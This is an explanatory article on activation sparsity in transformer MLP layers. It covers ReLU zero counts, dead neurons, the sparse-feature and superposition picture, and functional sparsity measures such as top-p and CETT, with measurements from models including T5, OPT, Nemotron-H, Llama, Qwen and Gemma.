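# Activation sparsity in the MLP layers of trained transformers

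## What does it mean for a transformer's neurons to be sparse?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current large language models and many image models. It represents each input token (a word, part of a word or a patch of an image) as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, or feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The MLP layer maps the token's vector to a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, and maps the result back to the original width. The coordinates of the hidden vector are the layer's neurons.

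Activation sparsity is the tendency of most of a transformer's MLP neurons to output zero, or close to zero, on any given token. The usual training objective doesn't explicitly reward this, since a language model's loss depends only on its predictions and not on how many neurons are active. Yet *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023) found that only about 3% of neurons were active on the average token in a trained T5-Base, a language model from Google. Sparsity matters to engineers because a program could skip the multiplications by zero. It also matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes internally. A popular theory holds that a model represents each input as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock, and sparse neurons look like what that theory predicts.

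### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

In its original form, and leaving out constant bias terms, the layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}}\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the number of neurons. In T5-Base, $x$ has 768 coordinates and the layer has 3,072 neurons, a typical ratio of four. Neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and a vector of output weights $v_i$. The dot product of $x$ and $k_i$ is a single number called the pre-activation, which is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. The activation function $\sigma$ converts the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, which scales $v_i$. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading $k_i$ as a key that detects a pattern and $v_i$ as the value that the layer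 retrieves when the pattern is present.

The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into exactly zero. Suppose four neurons have pre-activations 2, −1, 0.5 and −3. Their activations are 2, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the output is $2v_1+0.5v_3$. The second and fourth neurons contribute nothing, so deleting them for this token would not change the output. "Active" is therefore clearly defined in a ReLU model: a neuron is active on a token if its activation is strictly positive.

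The activation ratio is the share of a layer's neurons that are active on a token, averaged over tokens, and activation sparsity is one minus that ratio. If an average of 92 of the 3,072 neurons in a T5-Base MLP layer are active on a token, the activation ratio is 3% and the sparsity is 97%. Some papers use "sparsity" for the number or percentage of active neurons, so a lower figure means a sparser layer.

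Most current language models use a different design, the gated MLP, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) brought into transformers. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted its SwiGLU version, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Each neuron now has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}}\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

The first factor, the gate, multiplies the second. The function $\sigma$ is usually SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, or the similar GELU. As its input falls below zero, SiLU dips to about −0.28 and then rises back towards zero without reaching it, so such a layer has practically no exact zeros.

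A cutoff is the obvious repair, but it needs care. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, point out that treating every activation below some small positive number as inactive also throws away SiLU's negative values, some of which matter to the output. Nor does a small gate value guarantee a small contribution, since a gate of 0.05 times a second factor of 20 still puts a weight of 1 on $v_i$. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measure functional sparsity: the share of activations that one can set to zero on each token without a noticeable loss of performance. A figure of 90% thus reports different facts in the two cases. In a ReLU model it normally means that 90% of activations are zero already, and in a SiLU model that the model tolerates their removal. (A gated MLP can also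 use ReLU in its gate, and then the exact zeros return.)

### Why half the neurons are active before training

Before training, when a ReLU layer's weights are random, on average half its neurons already output zero. Suppose the biases are zero and neuron $i$'s input weights $k_i$ are drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero. For any nonzero input $x$, $k_i$ and $-k_i$ are equally likely and give pre-activations of equal size and opposite sign, so the pre-activation is positive with probability one half. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses this symmetry to work out how large a network's initial weights should be.

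If 3,072 neurons are drawn independently and each has a 50% chance of being active on a token, an average of 1,536 will be active, with a standard deviation of about 28. The activation ratio will therefore nearly always be within two percentage points of 50%. Measurements of real networks match this. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported around 50% true zeros after initialization in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, which studied networks that predate the transformer, and Li and colleagues recorded the same level in T5-Base before its first training step.

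A ReLU layer starts training with about half of its neurons inactive, so 50% is the baseline for every figure about ReLU models. A trained layer with 55% of its neurons inactive has barely changed, but a fall in the share of active neurons from 50% to a few percent needs an explanation. The baseline does not apply to SiLU models, where half of the gate's pre-activations start out negative but almost no activation is exactly zero.

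The symmetry argument fixes the average over random neurons, but not how often any single neuron is active across tokens. If the token vectors share a large common component, a neuron whose input weights align with that component will be active on almost every token, and one with the opposite weights on almost none, while the average across the layer's neurons stays at 50%.

### One average, several patterns

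People call a layer sparse when few neurons are active on each token, when each neuron is active on few tokens, or when some neurons are never active. Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity earlier. They use "population sparseness" when few neurons are active at a time and "lifetime sparseness" when a neuron responds strongly but rarely. A neuron that is inactive on every input in a large sample is called a dead neuron.

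The activation ratio can be the same in all of these situations. The table below shows six neurons in each of three imaginary layers. Each group of six digits represents one token, with 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Token 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Token 3 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
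| Token 4 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Active tokens per neuron | 2 2 1 1 1 1 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 1 1 1 1 |
| Activation ratio | 8/24 = 33% | 8/24 = 33% | 8/24 = 33% |

Consider three layers, each with six neurons and run on three tokens. In layers A and B, two neurons are active on every token. In A the active pair changes with the token, so the choice of pair carries information about the input. In B the pair is always the same, so the layer amounts to a dense layer of two neurons, and the other four are dead. In layer C each neuron is active on one token, as in A, but all six are active on the same token and none are active on the other two. The share of active neurons, averaged over tokens, always equals the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, averaged over neurons, because both are the number of active neuron-token pairs divided by the total number of pairs.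 This average is one third in all three layers, so distinguishing them requires looking at individual tokens and neurons.

Li and colleagues checked whether T5-Base resembles layer B by running 409,600 tokens through a trained model and recording how often each neuron in the first encoder layer was active. A few neurons were active on about half the tokens, and 93.5% were active on less than a tenth. None was dead, but the least active neuron fired on only about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four, so it would probably have appeared dead in a sample a hundredth of the size.

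In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta, using over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning that they never activated on any of the tokens. These neurons were in the first half of the network, and they account for much of the sparsity in the layers where they are common. Voita and colleagues note that a neuron that seems dead may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. If the tokens were independent, zero activations in 20 million would still be compatible with a true activation rate of about 1.5 in ten million. Testing on different data can help distinguish dead neurons from rarely active ones. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, reports that 99.7% of the dead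 neurons it identified in Rnj-1, a recent open-weight model, were dead on all four datasets tested.

Activation sparsity is easy to confuse with weight sparsity and mixture-of-experts routing. Weight sparsity means that some weights are zero for every input, whereas a neuron that is inactive on one token keeps its weights and may be active on the next. A mixture-of-experts architecture is sparse by design, because it divides the MLP layer into many smaller MLPs (experts) and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token.

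Routing and activation sparsity can occur in the same model. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for sparse neurons inside the experts that a router has already chosen. When the smallest 95% of activations were zeroed in one 512-neuron expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 284 neurons never had an activation large enough to survive. The average neuron was active on 5% of the tokens that reached the expert, but fewer than ten neurons were active 8.5 times as often, on more than 40% of those tokens. The expert is 95% sparse, but its activity is spread unevenly enough across neurons to put it a good way from layer A towards layer B.

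Brains show a similar mixture. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) found that a sound typically drove fewer than 5% of the recorded neurons in awake rats to high firing rates at any instant, and that half of the neurons tested did not change their firing in response to any stimulus.

### The sparse-feature picture

The neuron counts discussed so far are of wider interest because of a theory about features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Unlike neurons, features can't be observed directly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) notes that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, but defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

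In the sparse-feature picture, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the general model as

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j\,w_j ,$$

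where $h$ is an activation vector with $m$ coordinates, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The features are sparse if most of the $f_j$ are zero on any one input. The number of nonzero entries in a vector is its L0, and the same count applied to a layer's activations gives the number of active neurons.

Some neurons respond to one recognizable property, but many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network can use these directions to represent extra features, but the features then interfere slightly, so when one is present, others appear weakly present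 too.

Sparsity limits the harm from interference between features. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1. When the first feature is present at strength 1 and the second is absent, a readout along the second direction gives 0.1, an error small enough for a ReLU with a slightly negative bias to remove. Interference becomes a problem when many overlapping features are present together, which is rare if each feature is rare. For example, two independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens occur together on one token in 10,000.

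Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They noted that it is unclear how much of this generalizes to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues note, they also appear when features have orthogonal directions that are rotated away from the neurons' axes.

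If the picture is right, it should be possible to recover the features from the activations. Dictionary learning is the search for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer whose units are called latents. In the basic version it computes latents $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e)$ and a reconstruction $\hat h=W_d z+b_d$, and its training minimizes

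$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature, but they can't check this directly because the true features of a trained network are unknown. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones, which is a reason to doubt indirect scores.

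An SAE resembles a ReLU MLP layer. Both use a ReLU to compute nonnegative coefficients from an input vector, then use those coefficients to weight a sum of output vectors. Most of the coefficients are zero in both, so it is easy to treat the two kinds of zeros as one phenomenon. Szatkowski and colleagues, for instance, cite dictionary-learning papers as examples of activation sparsity helping interpretability, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP neurons with SAE latents directly.

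An SAE's latents are sparse because its training penalizes them for being active, but no such penalty acts on a transformer's neurons. The number of active neurons can also differ from the number of active features. A single feature whose direction has positive entries on 300 neurons could make all 300 active at once, and a single neuron could help represent dozens of features. The sparsity of neurons may therefore be a separate fact about how transformers train. It is evidence for sparse features only to the extent that a network without them would be less likely to end up with sparse neurons.

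## How few neurons are active in a trained ReLU transformer?

In the ReLU transformers that researchers have measured, the average token usually activates between 2% and 20% of an MLP layer's neurons, well below the 50% of an untrained layer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) first reported how low the share can be in *MoEfication*. They fine-tuned T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering exam questions about a passage. They then ran each task's training data through the models and recorded the share of positive activations for each input.

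In T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons, which is fewer than 205 of the 4,096 in a layer. The average could have been higher, up to 14.5% if the remaining 10% of inputs had activated every neuron. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* had earlier reported activation ratios of 10% to 50% in a model trained on a smaller dataset. Zhang and colleagues guessed that such a model, closer to the 50% baseline, was not making full use of its parameters.

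They also tested BERT-Large, an earlier Google language model that uses GELU. They replaced GELU with ReLU and continued the original pretraining for 400 steps. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 93.5% to 93.1%, and more than 80% of inputs then activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Because 400 steps is few compared with the roughly 10,000 steps of pretraining, most of the negative pre-activations were probably there before the switch.

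These counts include neurons whose activation is barely positive, so they can overstate how many neurons matter. A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a sense of how much. They randomly divided each layer of T5-Large into 128 groups of 32 neurons and, for each input, kept only the 20% of groups with the largest total activation. If 120 active neurons are scattered at random, nearly 80 groups will contain at least one, so keeping about 26 groups must discard many active neurons. Accuracy still fell only from 96.2% to 95.9% on sentiment, from 89.5% to 87.3% on inference between sentences, and from 81.3% to 80.0% on the exam questions.

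### T5, ViT and BERT layer by layer

Li and colleagues measured activation sparsity systematically in T5-Base, which they trained for 100,000 steps to fill in deleted stretches of text from C4, a large collection of web text. At the end of training, an average of 2.7% of neurons were active across the model's 24 MLP layers (the paper's abstract gives 3.0%), or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. The densest layer had 12.0% active (369 neurons), and the sparsest had 1.1% (34 neurons).

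Li and colleagues found similar sparsity in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by processing them in patches. The model normally uses GELU, so they trained a version with ReLU, which lowered its accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. On average, 6.3% of this version's neurons were active, about 194 of 3,072. Li and colleagues also pretrained BERT models with ReLU from the start, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in these models were active, in line with the converted BERT-Large of Zhang and colleagues.

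In both T5 and ViT, the first few and last few layers were denser than the middle layers. T5's sparsity across layers was almost the same on evaluation data as on training data, so it does not depend on the model having seen the text before. Fine-tuning T5 to answer questions did not change it much either, which makes these figures easier to compare with those from Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

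Histograms of BERT's pre-activations show where the zeros come from. At initialization the pre-activations are centred on zero, and early in training their mean moves below zero. How far it must move depends on the shape of the distribution. If the pre-activations in a layer were normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the activation ratio would be

$$P(z>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

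where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A ratio of 10% then requires a mean 1.3 standard deviations below zero, and T5-Base's 2.7% requires 1.9. Real pre-activations need not be normal, but the calculation suggests that a moderate shift, shared by most neurons, is enough to turn a half-active layer into a very sparse one.

### Networks that stay denser

Li and colleagues found less sparsity in MLP-Mixer than in transformers. This image model replaces attention with a "token-mixing" MLP, which combines information across the patches of an image. Its "channel-mixing" MLP processes each patch separately, as a transformer's MLP layer does. The first four channel-mixing layers were almost exactly as sparse as those of ViT, and most of the later ones were somewhat denser. In the token-mixing layers, more than half of the neurons were active, so training had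 not made them sparse. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers, with 384 neurons, are too narrow. That may be right, but token-mixing layers also receive a different kind of input, and the experiment does not separate the effects of width and input.

ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, had more than 10% of their activations above zero in every layer. One possible cause was batch normalization, which ResNets apply just before each ReLU. It recentres the pre-activations, so it might undo the shift below zero. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without it, which required a lower learning rate and a different initialization for each block, and sparsity stayed about the same in all but a few layers. Batch normalization therefore does not seem to be the cause, and the higher density of convolutional networks remains unexplained.

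### Rarely active neurons in T5, dead neurons in OPT

Dead neurons can account for part of a low activation ratio. If a share $d$ of a layer's neurons is dead and the others are active on an average share $r$ of tokens, the layer's activation ratio is

$$a=(1-d)\,r .$$

A layer has a ratio of 3% if it has no dead neurons and $r=3\%$, or if 70% of its neurons are dead and the rest are active on 10% of tokens.

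In T5-Base, the first encoder layer had no dead neurons, and 99% of its neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens. Li and colleagues describe the other layers as qualitatively similar, but the 99% figure may not hold in all of them. In a layer with an activation ratio of 1.1%, it would require nearly all neurons to be active on just over 1% of tokens. The sparsest layers must therefore either have very even activity across neurons or contain many neurons that are active on less than 1% of tokens.

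Activity was uneven in the smallest T5. Zhang and colleagues sorted the neurons in each layer into 64 groups by how often they were active together, then kept the best 20% of groups for each input. Some groups were kept for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%, whereas in a balanced layer each group would have been kept for 20%.

Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in the first half of the largest OPT model and practically none in the second half. The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones where the living neurons were active least often, so both factors in the formula lower the activation ratio there. Some other neurons were active only at the first few positions of a text and would count as dead in a sample that left those positions out.

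Sample size cannot explain the contrast with T5, because Voita and colleagues used about 50 times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, and a larger sample can only reduce the number of neurons that appear dead. Numerical precision also seems to matter little. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that storing OPT-6.7B's numbers with fewer bits hardly changed the count of dead neurons, which were again most common in the early layers.

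Model size probably explains part of the difference. The largest OPT model has about 300 times as many parameters as T5-Base, and the share of dead neurons generally rises with size within the OPT family. OPT-350M is the only model in the family with no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, after its attention and MLP layers, whereas the others apply it before. This is a comparison of finished models, not a controlled experiment. T5 is also a counterexample to the simple explanation that normalizing first causes dead neurons, since it normalizes before each layer and has none in the layer that Li and colleagues reported.

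The bias terms are another possible explanation. OPT adds a learned constant to each pre-activation and T5 does not. A sufficiently negative constant keeps a neuron's pre-activation below zero whatever the input. Without a constant, a neuron is dead only if its input weights have a zero or negative dot product with every token vector that reaches the layer, and this condition is harder to meet when the vectors point in many directions. This is a guess based on the two architectures, and testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without biases.

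Voita and colleagues argue that OPT's dead neurons are in the early layers because those layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that a large model can dedicate neurons to many of them. Such neurons are rarely active, or never active if their pattern is missing from the sample. Later layers must represent far more concepts, so they don't have enough neurons to do this. This fits the location of the dead neurons and their increase with model size, but it doesn't explain why T5, which also has to process words in its early layers, showed none.

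Training methods may matter too. *Aurora* reports that a large share of neurons are dead in the early layers of Rnj-1, but fewer than 0.1% in each layer after the tenth, using small thresholds instead of exact zeros. The paper connects neuron death to Muon, a recent optimizer, and suggests that initial weight size and model size may also have a strong influence. Neurons can die without Muon, as they did in the OPT models, which predate it.

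### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

For some years few large models used ReLU, so most of the evidence came from T5 and OPT. Recent work has added larger and more modern models. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA language model with 24 MLP layers, 4 attention layers and 24 Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. Its MLP layers use squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output and so keeps its zeros. Over 1,048,576 tokens of web text, 92.73% of activations were exactly zero, so on average about 1,560 of the 21,504 neurons in a layer were active per token.

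Zhu and colleagues counted the zeros after squaring the activations, and they note that squaring can round a tiny number to zero. This effect should be negligible, because only activations smaller than about $10^{-20}$ would vanish in the number format they used. They also trained a 162-million-parameter transformer, Modded-NanoGPT, and measured its sparsity every 300 steps on about 4.2 million tokens. Sparsity started at about 50%, as the symmetry argument predicts, and rose quickly to 82%. That left about 18% of neurons active, several times the share in the similarly sized T5-Base.

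Two other papers study gated models trained with ReLU in the gate, so their zeros are also exact. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.8% zeros in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 911 active neurons out of 5,632, or 16%, in a model of the same size trained without a penalty on activations.

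| Model | Measured by | Neurons per MLP layer | Share active | Active on average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Li and colleagues | 3,072 | 2.7% | 83 |
| ViT-B/16 with ReLU | Li and colleagues | 3,072 | 6.3% | 194 |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | Zhu and colleagues | 3,072 | 18% | 550 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Zhu and colleagues | 21,504 | 7.3% | 1,560 |
| Gated ReLU model, 1.5B | Lomeli and colleagues | 8,960 | 5.2% | 470 |
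| Gated ReLU model, 1.5B | Cetin and colleagues | 5,632 | 16% | 911 |

The share of active neurons differs by a factor of three between the two gated models, although they have the same number of parameters and their developers used the same optimizer (AdamW), weight decay and batch size. The sparser model had wider layers and was trained on 47 billion tokens instead of 30 billion, with a different mix of text and code. Any of these differences could be responsible, so a single figure such as T5's 3% is a poor guide to how sparse another ReLU transformer will be. The share is still far below the 50% baseline in all six models.

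The location of the sparsest layers also varies between models. Among the seven Nemotron-H layers for which Zhu and colleagues give separate figures, the first MLP layer is the sparsest, with 2.8% of neurons active, and the densest is near the middle of the network, with 13.5%. T5 has nearly the reverse pattern, with its sparse layers in the middle, while OPT's sparse layers are in the first half.

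Averages over whole texts vary little. In Nemotron-H, even the densest of the 256 test passages had 91.76% zeros, less than one percentage point below the mean. But each passage contained 4,096 tokens, so its average can hide large differences between tokens. Cetin and colleagues measured single tokens in a version of their model trained with a mild penalty on activations. The average token activated fewer than 30 neurons per layer, but the most active token in a layer often activated more than ten times that layer's average. Fragments of web addresses and contractions such as "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Names of places and substances activated many more, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context. Because of the penalty, the exact numbers may not apply to an ordinary ReLU model.

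## Are models without ReLU sparse too?

Models that use SiLU or GELU have almost no neurons that output exactly zero, but they still work well with many of their activations set to zero. In 13 pretrained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, Szatkowski and colleagues could set 44% to 74% of neuron activations to zero on each token while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy. This tolerance is a weaker property than the exact zeros of ReLU transformers, and it may not be specific to neurons, since the models also tolerate zeroing many entries of the vectors that enter the MLP layer.

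### Why the exact zeros disappear

GELU, like SiLU, shrinks negative pre-activations but doesn't make them zero, because it multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, which is always positive. A pre-activation of −5 becomes 0 under ReLU, about −0.0000014 under GELU and about −0.033 under SiLU.

Measurements confirm that exact zeros are rare. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found 1% zeros in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. Falcon's zeros probably come from rounding, because GELU's output shrinks so fast for inputs below −5. Lomeli and colleagues found 0.0002% zeros in a SiLU version of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports on a single model with both squared-ReLU and SwiGLU activations, where 85.7% of the squared-ReLU activations were zero but only about one in 85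 million of the SwiGLU activations were.

SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated MLP, according to *Prox* (2026), so for most current language models only functional sparsity is worth measuring.

### Four ways to decide what to remove

A measure of this type needs a rule for choosing which activations to remove and a limit on how much removing them may degrade the model. In a gated layer, let $a_i=\sigma(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$ be the full activation of neuron $i$. The neuron then adds the vector $n_i=a_i v_i$ to the layer's output.

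**A fixed threshold** removes every neuron with $|a_i|<\varepsilon$, using the same $\varepsilon$ in all layers. This works badly if layers operate at different scales. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *ReLU² Wins* that the average length of $n_i$ in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth, so a threshold suited to late layers removes too much from early ones.

**Top-k** keeps the $k$ largest activations by absolute value. Every token and layer then has the same sparsity, $1-k/d_{\text{ff}}$, so the rule can't show that some tokens need more neurons than others.

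**Top-p**, the rule that Szatkowski and colleagues use, keeps the smallest set of neurons $K$ for which

$$\sum_{i\in K}|a_i|\;\ge\;p\sum_i|a_i| .$$

$K$ is small when a few activations dominate and large when they are all similar in size. Szatkowski and colleagues apply the same $p$ to every layer, try a range of values, and record the accuracy and the average share of activations removed for each. The *critical sparsity* is the highest share removed at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For example, a model that originally scored 70% must still score at least 69.3%.

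**CETT**, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", looks at what neurons contribute to the output. Zhang, Song and colleagues introduced it. It removes the set $D$ of neurons whose contribution $n_i$ is shorter than a threshold, and compares the length of what is missing with the length of the full output:

$$\text{CETT}=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{i\in D}n_i\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_i n_i\big\rVert}.$$

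In LLaMA-2 7B, removing about 70% of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered average task performance by about 1%. Removing 95% lowered performance by more than 5%.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a measure called CETT-PPL-1%. Perplexity (PPL) is the exponential of a language model's average loss, so a 1% rise means the loss is about 0.01 higher. Their algorithm picks a CETT value, finds the threshold in each layer that produces it, and runs the model on validation text without the neurons below those thresholds. If perplexity rises by less than 1%, the algorithm tries a larger CETT value, and otherwise a smaller one, until the rise is almost exactly 1%. The model's sparsity is the share of neurons skipped at that point.

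The 1% limit is fairly safe. Across ten models, it lowered scores by an average of 0.16 percentage points on commonsense tasks and 0.30 on reading comprehension. Allowing a 5% rise lowered them by 0.50 and 2.21 points.

A small example shows how top-p and CETT can differ. Suppose five neurons have activations 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and their output vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal and have length 1.

- Top-p with $p=0.9$ needs activations that add up to 9 out of 10. The first three are enough, so it removes two neurons, for a sparsity of 40%.
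- CETT with a limit of 0.2 compares lengths. The full output has length $\sqrt{36+4+1+0.36+0.16}\approx6.44$. Without the last three neurons, the missing part has length $\sqrt{1+0.36+0.16}\approx1.23$, or 19% of the total. The sparsity is 60%.

CETT removes more neurons here because squaring makes small activations count for less. Now suppose the fifth neuron's output vector is five times as long. Its contribution then has length 2, so CETT keeps it and removes only the third and fourth neurons. Both rules now remove 40% of the neurons, but top-p removes the fourth and fifth, even though the fifth contributes as much as the second.

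Sparsity percentages from different measures are not directly comparable, even when they match. Szatkowski and colleagues found that top-p and top-k gave very similar curves of accuracy against sparsity. Keeping every activation above a fixed fraction of the largest one did worse in some settings.

In ReLU models, sparsity is usually higher by these same measures than by a count of zeros, because many positive activations are negligible. In one 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the activation ratio was 61% lower with CETT-PPL-1% than with the zero count. The measures also allow a fair comparison with SiLU. Luo and colleagues trained both types at five sizes and fitted curves to their activation ratios during training. The curves level off at 6% to 8% for ReLU and 38% to 41% for SiLU, so the SiLU models need about five times as many neurons per token by the same standard.

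### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on nine tasks, including science questions, trivia and commonsense reasoning. They thinned four vectors in each model, one at a time: the layer's input $x$, the up-projection (the values $u_i\cdot x$), the gate (the values $\sigma(g_i\cdot x)$) and the intermediate vector (the products $a_i$). The table shows the critical sparsity for four of the pretrained models.

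| Model | Input | Up-projection | Gate | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 31% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 43% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 42% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 42% | 53% | 74% |

The intermediate vector could be thinned the most in all 13 models, and larger models could generally be thinned more. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 6,900 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, more than four times as many as are active in the similarly sized Nemotron-H-8B. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on how much can be removed, since choosing a separate $p$ for each layer might allow more.

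Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks. It tended to be higher on tasks where a model scored higher, but there was no clear trend. Part of the variation could be noise, since the allowed loss is only 1% of a model's accuracy. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 500 correctly reaches that limit when it gets five more wrong.

Critical sparsity varied widely between tasks in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For the intermediate vector, it was 51% on WinoGrande (pronoun resolution), 81% on HumanEval (programming) and 83% on PIQA (physical common sense). The average was 68%, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture, but the two averages cover different tasks. On three tasks used for both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only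 slightly higher. The set of neurons that LLaDA needed also gradually changed as it filled in the text, so a program couldn't choose the neurons at the first step and reuse them throughout.

In mixture-of-experts models, individual experts were about as sparse as ordinary MLP layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. Average sparsity across its experts barely changed from task to task, though a few experts tolerated much more sparsity than the rest. *Partial Gating* reports perplexity at several sparsity levels for another mixture-of-experts model, whose SwiGLU layers have 576 neurons. Keeping the 288 largest activations (50% sparsity) raised perplexity by 0.4%, keeping 204 (65% sparsity) by 1.5%, and keeping 115 (80% sparsity) by 7%. A 1% limit on the increase in perplexity would therefore allow somewhere between 50% and 65% sparsity.

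Further training can raise or lower critical sparsity. After instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and fell from 71% to 60% in Qwen2.5-3B.

Results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are less encouraging. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version was slightly more robust on school mathematics, but its general knowledge score fell more sharply than the Instruct version's, because thinning made its answers longer and many hit the length limit. In *La RoSA*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) thinned the inputs to both attention and MLP layers in two reasoning models. Removing 25% of the entries lowered their scores on 500 mathematics problems from 87.6% to 85.0% and from 93.4%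 to 91.0%. Neither model kept 99% of its accuracy, so the critical sparsity on this test would be below 25%. Errors may accumulate over a long chain of steps, which short multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

### Why can the inputs be thinned as well?

The input vector $x$ had a higher critical sparsity than the gate in 10 of the 13 pretrained models, even though its entries are not neurons and haven't passed through an activation function in the MLP layer. In the other three, the gate's critical sparsity was higher by at most 2.2 percentage points. In the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, it was higher by about eight points, and Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that gates may have a higher critical sparsity than inputs in models above roughly 30 billion parameters.

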